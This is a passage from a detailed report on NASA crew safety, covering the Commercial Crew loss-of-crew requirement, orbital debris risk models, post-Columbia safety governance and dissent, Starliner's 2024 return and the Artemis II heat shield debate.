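That reply set a number but did not specify which debris model to use, whether inspections counted, or what NASA would do if a capsule's estimated loss-of-crew risk was 1 in 250.

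In September 2018, two months after GAO's findings, executives of both companies said they believed their vehicles met the loss-of-crew requirement. They knew their own calculations better than outsiders did, but the requirement could still be read in several ways, and they had an incentive to choose the reading that suited them.

### What NASA recorded in 2019 and 2020

According to the online entry for GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), the program determined in August 2019 that Boeing had met the loss-of-crew requirement in its contract, and made the same determination for SpaceX in March 2020. The program documented both determinations, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented.

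The entry doesn't give the final estimates or explain how either company reached them. It also doesn't mention the 1 in 500 limit for ascent and entry, which the panel had most firmly expected both companies to miss. The simplest reading is that a company that met "the loss of crew requirement" met all of it, but the entry doesn't rule out a separate waiver or change for that limit.

NASA certified SpaceX's system in November 2020. Boeing's Starliner was still uncertified in August 2025, although NASA had accepted its loss-of-crew figure six years earlier. Technical problems on Starliner's crewed test flight in 2024 had delayed its certification review, which NASA officials at that point planned to hold in early 2026.

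Boeing's determination also came four months before Starliner's uncrewed test flight in December 2019. On that flight, a timer problem kept the capsule from reaching its planned orbit and docking with the station, according to GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2020). The capsule landed successfully, so the flight didn't contradict the loss-of-crew estimate, but it should have lowered confidence in calculations made before a vehicle flies. NASA's limit on the chance of losing a mission was 1 in 55, so if Starliner had met that limit on its first trip to orbit, it would have had less than a 2% chance of failing to complete the mission.

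SpaceX had already flown its capsule to orbit without a crew in March 2019. Its determination came as NASA faced a shortage of astronauts on the station. In January 2020, GAO warned that the American side of the station would have a single astronaut from April and none by October unless a commercial capsule was ready or NASA bought another Soyuz seat. NASA said its spacewalks needed two astronauts and that it wouldn't plan any with only one aboard. The program had planned to do several of the remaining reviews and tests at the same time to get a capsule flying by March.

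There is no sign that this pressure changed the calculation. NASA officials told GAO that they wouldn't fly until it was safe, and Congress had just extended NASA's permission to buy Soyuz seats to the end of 2025. In its 2017 review, the panel had found no evidence that the program's leaders were putting schedule ahead of safety. Still, by March 2020 a finding that SpaceX fell slightly short would have been very inconvenient, and GAO's entry contained no estimate that the public could use to check the finding.

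### What probably closed the gap

The entry leaves out the explanation, so from these records we can only look at what changed for each vehicle and consider how much it could have helped.

| | Boeing's Starliner | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Debris model in the contract, as of 2018 | Former | Updated |
| Extra debris shielding | Yes | Yes |
| Extra parachute testing funded by NASA, as of April 2018 | About $27 million | About $34 million |
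| NASA's determination | August 2019 | March 2020 |

The shielding is the clearest real improvement. Program officials told GAO that both companies had added it to reduce the risk from debris and improve their loss-of-crew figures. Debris was the largest contributor to the risk for both vehicles, so better shielding could have substantially reduced the total.

Parachutes were the other main source of risk for both, and they mattered more for the ascent and entry limit. NASA paid for additional tests, but passing a few dozen tests can't directly lower the estimate of a small failure probability by much. Suppose engineers estimated that a parachute system would fail once in 1,000 landings, and gave that estimate as much weight as 1,000 trials. They would need 1,000 successes in a row to halve it. $34 million would cover that many tests only if each cost no more than $34,000, which is implausibly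 little for dropping a capsule from an aircraft. If they gave their estimate a tenth of that weight, they would still need 100 successes in a row.

Tests can help faster when engineers find a weak part and replace it, or measure the forces on the lines and find that their estimates were too pessimistic.

Better analysis of debris damage could also lower the companies' risk estimates. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported that NASA and the companies were working to understand how much damage a capsule could tolerate. If analysts had assumed that a certain kind of hit was always fatal, and tests showed that the capsule survived a quarter of those hits, the estimated risk from them would fall by a quarter without any change to the hardware. The lower estimate is legitimate if the tests are good, because the earlier one overstated the risk.

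NASA also used the risk analysis to set rules that allow a launch only if the weather would give the crew a good chance of surviving an abort. In the earlier example of a rocket that fails once in 100 launches and an abort system that fails one time in ten, the risk during ascent is 0.001. If bad weather caused a fifth of the failed aborts, a rule that prevented all of those failures would reduce the risk by 0.0002, a tenth of the total allowed for ascent and entry. The requirements exclude only precautions that the station implements, so a company could probably count a weather rule toward meeting them.

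It is less clear whether inspections counted toward the requirement. According to the panel, they made up the difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 270. But the contracting officer told GAO that both contracts required 1 in 270 without operational mitigations. If that was still true in 2019 and 2020, inspections made the crews safer but did not help either company meet the requirement. If NASA had by then changed the contracts to match the panel's account, a capsule with a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 200 could have met the requirement with the help of inspections by the station's cameras.

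The choice of debris model probably matters most for Boeing. In 2018 its contract still used the old model, so Boeing didn't have to offset the increase in calculated risk that came with the update, whereas SpaceX did. On this reading of the contracts, SpaceX must have done more through hardware, testing or analysis to pass, unless its capsule was less exposed to debris to begin with. The two findings of compliance therefore don't show that the capsules were equally safe.

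There is a fair argument for leaving Boeing's contract unchanged. NASA had agreed to a fixed price for a capsule that met a limit under one model, and a company required to meet every later update would be bidding on an unknown amount of work. NASA could have kept the old model for the contract and used the new one to decide whether to fly. That was roughly the plan for the agency certification review, at 1 in 150.

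### Whether the number worked as a gate

The program manager repeatedly told GAO that the loss-of-crew metric was best used as a design tool, and the record supports her. The analysis identified debris and parachutes as the main risks for both vehicles, and NASA and the companies then spent money and effort on addressing them. The panel thought the figures were very uncertain but considered this list of risks the most valuable part of the exercise.

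But the companies might have done less if the number had been only a design tool. Both had fixed-price contracts, and a binding requirement gave them a reason to pay for extra shielding. NASA's human-rating policy alone couldn't give them that reason, because it applied only to NASA's own developments, as NASA noted in 2010. NASA also covered some of the cost. It had committed about $61 million to extra parachute testing, just under 1% of the two contracts' combined maximum value of $6.8 billion.

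The number was therefore a target that worked partly as a gate. The companies had to take it seriously because they couldn't be sure NASA would certify a capsule that missed it. NASA never reported that either finished capsule had missed it, so the case doesn't show what NASA would do if a vehicle it badly needed fell just short, at 1 in 250.

The Commercial Crew case offers some evidence about when to apply a gate. If NASA had canceled both contracts in 2015 because the program expected a shortfall, it would have lost a capsule that it later found compliant and that has since carried crews safely. Waiting until certification gave the companies about five years to improve, but it left NASA with far fewer alternatives by the time it had to decide.

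NASA had hired two companies partly so that it would never have to accept an unwanted risk just to keep astronauts on the station. A second supplier gives NASA more freedom to enforce a limit when the two designs have different weaknesses. For loss of crew, though, the second company was less of a safeguard than it seemed, because both capsules would spend months docked amid the same orbital debris and both depended on parachutes, so they were likely to miss the requirement together.

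NASA did insist on some conditions that had little to do with the overall loss-of-crew estimate. After a Falcon 9 accident, investigators traced the likely causes to liquid oxygen trapped inside the wrapping of the rocket's helium tanks. SpaceX redesigned the tanks, and NASA began demanding tests on them. The panel called understanding the tanks properly "an absolutely essential precursor" to certification. Although it had been willing to let NASA accept a missed loss-of-crew figure, it wouldn't accept a tank that engineers didn't understand, however much or little the tank added to the calculated risk. This requirement came from engineering judgement about one part, and it was closer to a firm condition for certification than the loss-of-crew figure was.

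NASA officials told GAO that Commercial Crew was the first program to use loss of crew as a safety threshold. GAO therefore asked NASA in 2018 to document its lessons after certification was complete. NASA agreed, but by August 2025 it had not done so and was waiting for Boeing's review. Meanwhile, it had issued new rules for lunar landers, including rules on crew-risk thresholds. NASA could still help designers most by publishing each capsule's loss-of-crew estimate before and after every major change, all calculated with the same debris model. Designers could then see how much the shielding and parachute work had reduced the risk.

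## Orbital debris and whether the largest modelled risk can be reduced

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported in January 2018 that orbital debris, the largest item in the risk calculation for both Commercial Crew capsules, also dominated the estimate for Orion and was the main contributor to two of the space station's top three safety risks. Boeing and SpaceX did not create the debris, so if nobody can reduce the risk from it, they have a good excuse when a capsule misses its limit because of debris, and NASA has a reason to relax the limit. The excuse is much weaker if designers and operators can reduce the risk.

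A capsule that takes a crew to the station stays docked for about six months so that the crew can return in it, either on schedule or in an emergency. During that time, fragments of old rockets and satellites, as well as natural particles called micrometeoroids, can hit its heat shield and walls.

Protection against orbital debris depends on the debris's size. Hyde, Lear and Cline, in *MMOD Risk to the International Space Station*, explain that operators can track objects of about 10 centimeters or more and steer the station clear of them, which they had done 38 times by February 2024. Shields stop the smallest particles. The danger comes from debris between these sizes, which is too small to track and avoid but too large for the shields to stop.

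### From particles to a probability

NASA's analysts use a program called Bumper, which divides the surface of a spacecraft into small flat pieces. For each piece, a model of the particle flux predicts how many particles will hit it, and their sizes, speeds, directions and densities. A "ballistic limit equation", based on test shots at samples of the shielding, then gives the smallest particle that would get through at a given speed and angle. Bumper adds up the particles above that size, over every piece and the whole stay, to get the expected number of penetrations.

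To get from there to a loss-of-crew figure, analysts also have to estimate how many penetrations would kill or disable someone. Suppose particles penetrate a capsule's vulnerable surfaces 0.0013 times per square meter per year, and one penetration in five would be fatal. That makes 0.00026 critical hits per square meter per year. With 10 square meters of vulnerable surface and a stay of 210 days, the expected number of critical hits is:

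N = 0.00026 × 10 × 210/365 ≈ 0.0015

If hits arrive at random and independently, the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − exp(−N)

For this capsule, that is about 1 in 669.

| Case (illustrative) | Vulnerable area | Stay | Debris risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 m² | 210 days | About 1 in 669 |
| Half the time | 10 m² | 105 days | About 1 in 1,337 |
| Half the area | 5 m² | 210 days | About 1 in 1,337 |
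| Half of both | 5 m² | 105 days | About 1 in 2,674 |

Halving the time or the area halves the risk because N is small. (A designer can rarely halve the size of a capsule, but better shielding can shrink the part of it that is vulnerable.)

The risk to crews from debris depends heavily on the share of penetrations that are fatal. Hyde and colleagues calculated a 78.6% chance of at least one critical penetration of the station, or of a Russian ship docked to it, between 1998 and 2030. Their figures imply that an average Soyuz capsule, docked for 210 days, had about a 1 in 100 chance of a penetration. If more than about 38% of these penetrations were fatal, debris alone would push a capsule's risk above a limit of 1 in 270. But their definition of failure includes holes that barely pierce the wall, which a crew might not notice.

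### How good the models are

NASA's ORDEM model estimates the flux of human-made debris, and a separate model covers meteoroids. *ORDEM 4.0* (Matney, Vavrin and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind ORDEM. For the smallest particles, NASA still relies on marks in the windows and radiators of Shuttles that flew between 1995 and 2011, because no sensor of similar size and quality has flown since. Those surfaces recorded particles up to about 1 millimeter across. The main radar that NASA uses to fit the model detects debris as small as about 5.5 millimeters. A second radar detects debris as small as 2 or 3 millimeters, but its data are harder to interpret.

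That leaves a gap between the Shuttle's impact marks and the radar data. The particles that threaten the weakest parts of the station are mostly between 1 and 2 millimeters, where the model is least certain. Hyde and colleagues say the flux in the millimeter range could be wrong by a factor of two or more. That error alone could move the station's 78.6% figure to anywhere from 50% to 90%.

The same error would matter to a capsule that only just meets 1 in 270. If debris contributes the 1 in 669 from the example, doubling the flux would raise the total risk to about 1 in 192, and halving it would lower the total to about 1 in 338. The real calculations were at least as uncertain. Bergin's *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* quotes a member of the advisory panel who said in 2017 that one estimate of 1 in 300 for overall risk could vary from 1 in 140 to 1 in 1,200.

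Uncertainty also depends on a spacecraft's altitude. According to NASA, engineers have relatively high confidence in the model at the altitudes where the Shuttle flew, but the model relies more on assumptions higher up, where nobody has collected impact data. In 2011, the National Academies urged NASA to do more to reduce the uncertainty in its debris models, and called information about that uncertainty "critical" to comparing ways of operating a spacecraft.

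NASA revises its debris model when new data arrive or the environment changes. GAO dates the update that hurt Commercial Crew to 2014, and it was probably ORDEM 3.0. ORDEM 3.0 sorts debris by density, which matters because a steel particle 1.1 millimeters across can get through a Soyuz wall that stops aluminum particles up to 1.8 millimeters across. Dense particles such as steel and copper now account for about two thirds of the calculated risk to the station.

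Version 3.1 added newer measurements and a new analysis of three large debris clouds. Version 3.2 followed in early 2022, after Russia destroyed its own satellite Cosmos 1408 in a weapons test. In April 2025, NASA was still working on version 4.0, which will replace the assumption that every particle is a sphere with a choice of rods, disks and squat cylinders. Hyde and colleagues expected shape to significantly affect the calculated risk and planned to repeat their analysis with the new version, so a capsule's estimated risk could change again even if the capsule itself does not.

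### What NASA and its contractors can change

A designer can't remove debris from orbit, but several other inputs to the calculation are choices. The table shows four of these choices, each applied separately to the capsule with a debris risk of 1 in 669.

| Measure (illustrative) | Debris risk per mission | Main cost | Commercial Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding that stops half the dangerous particles | 1 in 1,337 | Weight and money | Both companies added shielding |
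| A docking port with half the flux | 1 in 1,337 | Other ships lose that port | Not among the steps the panel listed |
| A stay of 105 days | 1 in 1,337 | Twice as many launches | Not among the steps the panel listed |
| Inspection, with a rescue vehicle | About 1 in 1,230 | Camera time and a second spacecraft | Inspection planned, rescue assumed in the calculation |

The best evidence that shielding reduces the risk comes from the Russian ships. Before 2012, the shields on the crewed Soyuz and the Progress cargo ship failed against 2-millimeter aluminum particles. Extra layers raised the failure size to about 2.5 millimeters, and the station's calculated risk of a penetration fell from 9.01% in 2012 to 5.17% in 2013. Hyde and colleagues attribute the fall to the shielding, although the station's altitude and the debris around it also vary from year to year in their model.

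Half a millimeter made so much difference because the model gives about a hundred times fewer debris particles at 2 millimeters than at 1. Above 2 millimeters, the numbers fall more slowly, so each further improvement in the shield reduces the risk by less. The strongest shields on the station can stop 10-millimeter aluminum particles, but a capsule has to carry its shielding up and back down. Under NASA's rule that a system should be as safe as reasonably practicable, the case for more shielding is strong for particles up to about 2 millimeters and weaker for larger ones.

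Engineers also don't need to cover the whole station, because fifteen areas that make up less than 4% of its surface account for 60% of its penetration risk.

Where a ship docks can matter as much as its shield. By Hyde and colleagues' figures for each port, a Progress docked at the rear of the station's Russian service module had about 0.007 expected penetrations a year, compared with 0.014 at the port on a neighboring docking compartment. The comparison is approximate because the two ports were used over roughly the same period but not equally each year. But a station has few sheltered ports, and they can become unusable. After cracks appeared in the tunnel leading to the rear port in 2019, operators essentially sealed the tunnel off from the rest of the station.

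Shorter stays would reduce the risk to each astronaut but make NASA more likely to lose a crew, because keeping the station crewed would take more flights. Suppose ascent and entry together carry a risk of 0.0020, the most that NASA allows. With the debris risk added, the total is about 0.0035 (1 in 286) for a 210-day mission and about 0.0027 (1 in 364) for a 105-day mission. Covering 210 days with two of the shorter missions would carry a combined risk of about 0.0055. Under a per-mission limit, the change would still count as an improvement.

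Inspection reduces the debris risk only if the crew can repair the damage they find or return in another vehicle. Suppose two thirds of the capsule's debris risk comes from damage that does no harm until re-entry, such as a hole in the heat shield. If cameras find 70% of that damage and a rescue succeeds 98% of the time, the debris risk falls from 1 in 669 to about 1 in 1,230. Adding the better shield would bring it to about 1 in 2,460.

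The 2024 Starliner test flight showed the value of a second vehicle, although the problem was faulty thrusters rather than debris. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024*, NASA kept the two astronauts on the station and planned to bring them home in a SpaceX Dragon. The station could support extra people for two or three more months, and its managers had already stocked Dragon spacesuits for emergencies. Starliner landed without a crew after another thruster failed on the way down.

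Some measures that reduce the debris risk increase another risk. Orion can avoid most debris by leaving low Earth orbit quickly, but its planners wanted the first crew to stay there long enough to test the life support system while they could still get home fast. In its 2018 review, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought the planners had balanced the two risks reasonably well. It expected later flights to spend less time in low Earth orbit as NASA gained confidence in the equipment.

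Debris risk is irreducible only in the sense that a spacecraft's designer cannot change the debris environment. Governments can change it. The Cosmos 1408 test deliberately made it worse, and the panel wanted the United States to lead an international effort to limit new debris. Such an effort would not help a capsule due to fly next year, but shielding might.

### What debris has done so far

By April 2025, there were no known penetrations of critical parts of the station, which is consistent with the model. If 1.2 of the 1.54 penetrations expected by 2030 should have happened by April 2025, the chance of seeing none would be about 30%, or about 55% if the true flux were half the modelled value. The lack of known penetrations is therefore mild evidence that the model is too pessimistic. However, a penetration may have gone unnoticed, because equipment hides most of the station's inner walls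 and a crew could mistake a slow leak from a tiny hole for one of the leaks they already know about.

Two crews have nevertheless had to return in a different spacecraft because of damage attributed to particle strikes. In December 2022, a Soyuz docked at the station lost its coolant through a hole in a radiator. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a micrometeoroid and sent up an empty Soyuz as a replacement. In November 2025, China postponed the return of its Shenzhou-20 crew after finding small cracks in a window of their capsule. The China Manned Space Agency said debris had most likely caused the cracks. The crew came home in the next crew's capsule, and China launched an empty one for the crew still in orbit.

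Both explanations are inferences from the damage. The Soyuz radiator was on a section that burns up during re-entry, so nobody could examine the hole on the ground.

These cases are hard to fit into the calculations. Hyde and colleagues evidently don't count the Soyuz leak as a critical penetration, since they look at holes in cabin walls and tanks and at damage to windows and powered equipment. But the leak disabled the spacecraft, so a loss-of-crew model has to include hits of that kind. Nobody was hurt in either case because there was a safe place to wait and another spacecraft could be sent.

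A crew whose capsule is damaged may need to evacuate before a replacement arrives. NASA once estimated the chance of having to evacuate the station, for any reason, at about 1 in 60 per year, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The replacement Soyuz took about ten weeks to arrive, so a crew with no working capsule would have about a 1 in 300 chance of needing one during such a wait. The overall risk is small because the capsule would have to be damaged first, but it is a reason to keep a spare ready to launch.

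### Honeycutt's doubt about the ranking

At a March 2026 briefing before Artemis II, NASA's John Honeycutt questioned whether debris should be ranked as the largest risk. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reports that he agreed the danger was real but asked, "when have the last two bad events occurred?" He answered that they occurred on the way up, presumably meaning Challenger and Columbia, since foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. He thought people could fool themselves by trusting the model's ranking.

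The usual reply is that a few flights can't disprove a small probability. If the risk of debris killing a Shuttle crew had been 1 in 300 per flight, NASA would still have had about a 64% chance of flying all 135 missions without such a loss.

The Shuttle's risks are also a poor guide to those of a capsule at the station. Bergin notes that debris traditionally ranked third among the Shuttle's dangers, behind launch and landing. The new capsules have abort systems that the Shuttle lacked, which reduces the risk of launch, and they stay in orbit for months instead of a week or two, so debris can become their largest risk even if it is no more common. The capsule in the example would have a debris risk of only about 1 in 10,000 on a 14-day flight.

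That part of the reply is weaker for Artemis II, a ten-day trip. At the same exposure per day, its debris risk would have been about 1 in 14,000, far too small to be the dominant risk. Orion is a different vehicle on a different path, so its real figure could be much higher, but the estimate would also rely on the model at altitudes where it has less data. Honeycutt had better grounds for doubt about his own mission than he would have had about a six-month stay at the station.

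He may also be right because the model leaves out some dangers, though no count of flights would settle this. Debris is relatively easy to model because the particles arrive at a roughly steady rate and engineers can test a shield by firing pellets at it, but the model doesn't include hidden flaws, such as one in an engine. In the example, debris makes up about 40% of a modelled risk of 1 in 270. Benjamin and colleagues suggest at least doubling the modelled risk of a new vehicle to allow for unmodelled flaws. If those flaws did double the total, debris would make up only about 20% of it. Shielding against debris would still be worthwhile, but the unmodelled flaws would be the largest danger.

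NASA could test the debris part of the risk ranking without waiting for an accident. It already compares its debris model with surfaces exposed on the Hubble telescope and at one of the station's docking ports. A large sensor in the station's orbit that counted particles of 1 to 3 millimeters would help fill the gap between the sizes recorded by impact marks on the Shuttle and those detected by radar. Within a few years, it could show whether the debris flux is closer to half or double the current estimate.

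## Who may accept the remaining risk, and what dissent can do

Better shields and better data can reduce the risk from debris but can't remove it, so somebody has to accept the remaining risk before every crewed flight. At NASA, one named manager makes that decision, independent officials must agree, and anyone inside the agency who objects can appeal as far as the Administrator. Much of this system is a response to the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in February 2003.

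### What the Columbia board found

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's structure and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that came off the external tank and broke Columbia's wing. The board found safety offices that were funded by the programs they were supposed to check, though it had expected to find a strong safety organization.

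Programs paid NASA's field centers for safety work, so a program's budget affected how much checking it received. A safety engineer who held up a launch was therefore delaying the program that paid for the engineer's work. The board thought that cost and schedule pressure could easily influence safety discussions under this arrangement, even if nobody intended it.

One official at Johnson Space Center held four roles across the center, the Shuttle program and NASA headquarters. He advised the program on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he had to assess his own work.

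After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding came from the programs they oversaw. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the presidential commission investigating it asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give its head that authority. In 1990, Congress's auditors said NASA should fund its safety staff centrally, but NASA still hadn't done so when Columbia was lost.

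Before the Columbia accident, the headquarters safety office reviewed preparations for Shuttle launches and signed the certificate of flight readiness. The signature was a weak safeguard because safety staff couldn't do detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they had to approve the program's conclusions or argue against people who knew more. The board also found that Shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, numerical or otherwise, even when they had the tools to do better.

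The engineers who studied the foam strike during the flight had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. NASA had an anonymous reporting system, but the board found in interviews that people still had trouble getting minority opinions heard further up the hierarchy. The board contrasted this with the US Navy's nuclear reactor program, where leaders ask for bad news and managers must critically examine a proposal themselves if nobody disagrees with it.

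The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a research center that independently checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as how much customers spent on each launch.

### What NASA changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA headquarters fund a technical engineering authority to verify launch readiness and decide which events counted as anomalies. Only this authority would be able to waive the Shuttle's technical standards, according to the text reprinted by Spaceflight Now. Board member Stephen Turcotte gave the reason, as Warwick reported in *Flight International*: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before the Shuttle flew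 again.

By March 2004, NASA had set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to carry out independent tests and analysis (NASA, 2004). It later appointed technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine, which NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe as how it carried out the board's recommendation. According to NASA's governance handbook (2023), their authority comes from the Administrator, and NASA appoints and funds them separately from the programs. NASA reviewed that funding in 2018 and appears to have kept it (*BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, NASA, 2018).

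NASA's version gives the technical authorities less power than the board wanted. The program manager accepts the risk and remains responsible for safety, so he or she can't leave it to others, but the technical authorities have to concur. If they refuse to relax a requirement, the manager can accept the refusal, drop the request or ask for a decision at a higher level, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*. A technical authority can therefore delay a decision and force senior officials to review it, but the Administrator can overrule the technical authority.

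The governance handbook's printed expiry date was June 30, 2025, according to NASA Watch's *Someone Is Trying To Erase NASA's DEIA Directives* (2025). Part of the structure the handbook describes has since changed. In May 2026, NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer, and that its mission directorates would report directly to the Administrator. NASA said this would protect the "autonomy" of critical engineering decisions.

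The change does separate engineers from programs in one respect, because the two sides of a dispute no longer have a common boss below the Administrator. Under the 2023 structure, the associate administrator oversaw both the mission directorates and the technical authorities.

But Kshatriya is now responsible for two of the checks. Under Bayt's rules for lunar landers, the chief engineer must concur in a waiver of the loss-of-crew requirement, and the associate administrator signs the human-rating certificate. If those rules still apply as written, Kshatriya would do both. An engineer's dissent would also pass through one fewer independent reviewer before reaching the Administrator. This is the same kind of mistake as the overlap at Johnson before Columbia, though it is less serious because Kshatriya doesn't work for the program he is checking.

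### Accepting a risk, step by step

Suppose analysts estimate a capsule's loss-of-crew risk at 1 in 200, against a requirement of 1 in 270, and engineers can't close the gap before the planned launch. NASA's 2022 risk procedures set out what must happen before the capsule can fly.

The responsible manager must first check whether they have the authority to accept the risk. The Administrator sets the overall risk posture for human spaceflight, and each program's risk plan states which risks its manager may accept. If accepting a risk would make it doubtful that a requirement will be met, the manager must pass the decision to a higher level or have the requirement changed.

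NASA treats changing or waiving a requirement as a decision to accept risk, so both must go through the same procedure. Canceling a promised flight test can also count as accepting risk. NASA's decision to let companies leave life support out of their uncrewed lunar landers may therefore deserve the same scrutiny as a failure to meet a numeric safety requirement, if an earlier test commitment included that equipment.

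The manager then makes the case for flying, which must include a finding that NASA has done everything practical to remove or reduce the risk. A manager therefore can't accept a 1 in 200 risk just because reducing it would be inconvenient. For an important decision, the manager must also compare the alternatives.

Next, the technical authorities consider whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the power to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. To agree that it is acceptable, they must also agree that the decision strikes the right balance between safety, mission success, cost and schedule. This is hard to reconcile with the Columbia board's advice to keep the people who own technical requirements separate from those responsible for cost and schedule.

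| Who acts | What they decide | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible manager | Whether to accept the risk | Signature, technical case, assumptions, evaluation of total risk, reasons |
| Technical authorities | Whether the case is sound, the manager has the power to decide, and the risk is acceptable | Signatures, with agreement or refusal |
| The crew's spokesperson and supervisors | Whether the crew will take the risk | Formal consent |
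| Next level of management | What to do if a technical authority refuses | The outcome of the dispute |

Even if every technical authority agrees, the manager must report the decision one level up so that someone can track the total risk. Otherwise a program could accept ten separate risks of 1 in 2,000 that each look small and end up with a combined risk of about 1 in 200. The program must also set a date for reviewing the assumptions behind each decision.

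Under the risk procedures, the astronauts' official spokesperson and their supervisors consent to the risk on the astronauts' behalf. The governance handbook, however, allows the astronauts themselves to agree. An astronaut whose supervisor consents for them may find it hard to refuse, especially after years of training for one flight.

NASA has one named person accept each risk because it believes, as the *Waiver FAQs* puts it, that "if you can't identify the one person responsible, then no one is really responsible." Members of a committee share the blame, so each may feel little of it.

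### How a formal dissent works

According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, dissent had often led to changes that improved safety, but some dissenting views had never reached the right decision-makers. NASA therefore created a formal route for them, which it now calls formal dissent.

The governance handbook gives a team member who has doubts about a decision three choices: agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or raise a formal dissent. A dissenter must ask NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it through the formal dissent process. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and jointly present them to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can keep appealing, up to the Administrator. Any official who overrules a lower-level decision has to explain why.

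According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), technical authorities look after this process. That gives a junior engineer some help from outside the program's chain of command.

A dissent must also have "a clear and sound rationale", which excludes "vague or unyielding opposition". This keeps one stubborn person from stopping work indefinitely, but the most important worries can be vague at first. During Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted pictures of the wing because they didn't know how badly the foam had damaged it. Without those pictures, they would have struggled to prove that the crew were in danger. In such a case, the useful dissent is a demand for more information, and officials should require less proof for that than for canceling a flight.

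### STS-121 and a dissent that stopped short of an appeal

STS-121 was the second Shuttle flight after Columbia. At its readiness review in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, declared the Shuttle not ready. Foam could still break away from parts of the external tank called ice-frost ramps, and they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the flight.

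Neither appealed. They thought that if foam damaged the Shuttle, its crew could shelter in the space station and wait for another vehicle. Administrator Michael Griffin supported the launch. The Shuttle flew on July 4 and returned safely.

Their position makes sense because the danger to the vehicle differs from the danger to the crew. If the foam had a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the Shuttle unable to return, and shelter and rescue would save the crew nine times out of ten, the risk of losing the crew from this cause would be 1 in 1,000. An official could reasonably call the risk to the Shuttle unacceptable and still not oppose the launch on crew-safety grounds.

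Estimates of likelihood played a part in the decision but didn't settle it. The program had rated foam loss from the ramps as "probable" and its possible effect as "catastrophic", but Griffin disagreed with "probable". If a rating on a risk chart had automatically stopped the flight, the argument would have been about whether the rating was right.

An appeal might have achieved little anyway, because it would have gone to Griffin, who had already heard both men. But their refusal to declare the Shuttle ready and Griffin's decision to go ahead were both public, so if the ramps had destroyed the Shuttle, nobody could have claimed that Griffin had not been warned.

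STS-121 was probably also the launch the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had in mind when it criticized managers for concentrating on two hazards. A strong dissent can have that side effect, because everyone examines the disputed part and pays less attention to the other hazards.

### Starliner and an argument that kept the crew off

In June 2024, several thrusters on Boeing's Starliner failed as it approached the space station with two astronauts aboard. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely. In August, NASA decided to return it without a crew, saying that the uncertainty and the lack of agreement among its experts didn't meet its requirements for human spaceflight.

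In 2006, Griffin went ahead with a launch even though his chief engineer and safety chief disagreed with it. In 2024, NASA treated disagreement among experts as a reason to keep the crew off Boeing's Starliner. Circumstances explain much of the difference, because the astronauts in 2024 were already at the station and could come home in a SpaceX Dragon. Caution therefore meant only several more months of their time and some embarrassment for Boeing.

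In 2024, officials needed to know what these particular thrusters would do on one trip home. The formal finding that Boeing met the 1 in 270 limit was little help, because it was made before the capsule flew.

Suppose half of the experts put the risk of the return at 1 in 1,000 and the other half put it at 1 in 50. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average risk of about 1 in 95. If Dragon could bring the astronauts home at a risk of 1 in 500, NASA should choose Dragon without first finding out which group is right, because the disagreement already raises the estimated risk well above Dragon's.

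Starliner landed in September, and a crew would probably have survived the trip. NASA couldn't have known that when it decided in August to return the capsule without a crew, so the outcome doesn't make the decision wrong.

NASA's later investigation was much more critical of how the decision was made. When Administrator Jared Isaacman released the results in February 2026, he said NASA had let its wish for two working crew vehicles influence engineering and operational decisions, and that arguments over how to bring the astronauts home had turned into unprofessional conduct. The engineers who favored caution prevailed this time, but people who have sat through such meetings may be less willing to speak up in the next one. The formal process can get a dissenter a hearing with a senior manager, but it can do little about how colleagues behave in the meantime.

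### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA had chosen the design of Orion's heat shield years before anyone met to approve Artemis II. On a 2014 test flight, the capsule's shield was made of a material called Avcoat packed into a honeycomb, as Apollo's had been. The honeycomb was slow to make and some of its seams cracked during manufacture, so NASA switched to large blocks of Avcoat, a decision it dates to 2015. Wattles reports in *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw* that the new shield first flew on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022 and came back with pieces missing.

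By then, technicians had already fitted a nearly identical shield to the Artemis II capsule. NASA decided to keep it and change the re-entry path. It argued that changing how it made the blocks would introduce new uncertainties.

Before settling on that plan, NASA asked a team led by Paul Hill, its former director of mission operations, to check it. Hill told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that he went into the first meeting, in April 2024, expecting to tell the engineers the plan would never work, but they changed his mind. The blocks weren't porous enough, so as they heated, gas built up inside them and cracked the shield. A steeper descent would avoid the kind of heating that caused this.

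Hill's team was independent of the Orion program, though not of NASA, which appointed it. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the team, called the shield "a deviant heat shield" and said NASA wouldn't want to give it to its astronauts, but he still thought NASA understood the problem well enough to fly.

Charlie Camarda, a heat shield researcher who flew on the first Shuttle mission after Columbia, called the plan "crazy". He told Wattles that he had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen, and that they could have fixed the shield long before if they hadn't kept putting it off. Other former NASA employees agreed with him.

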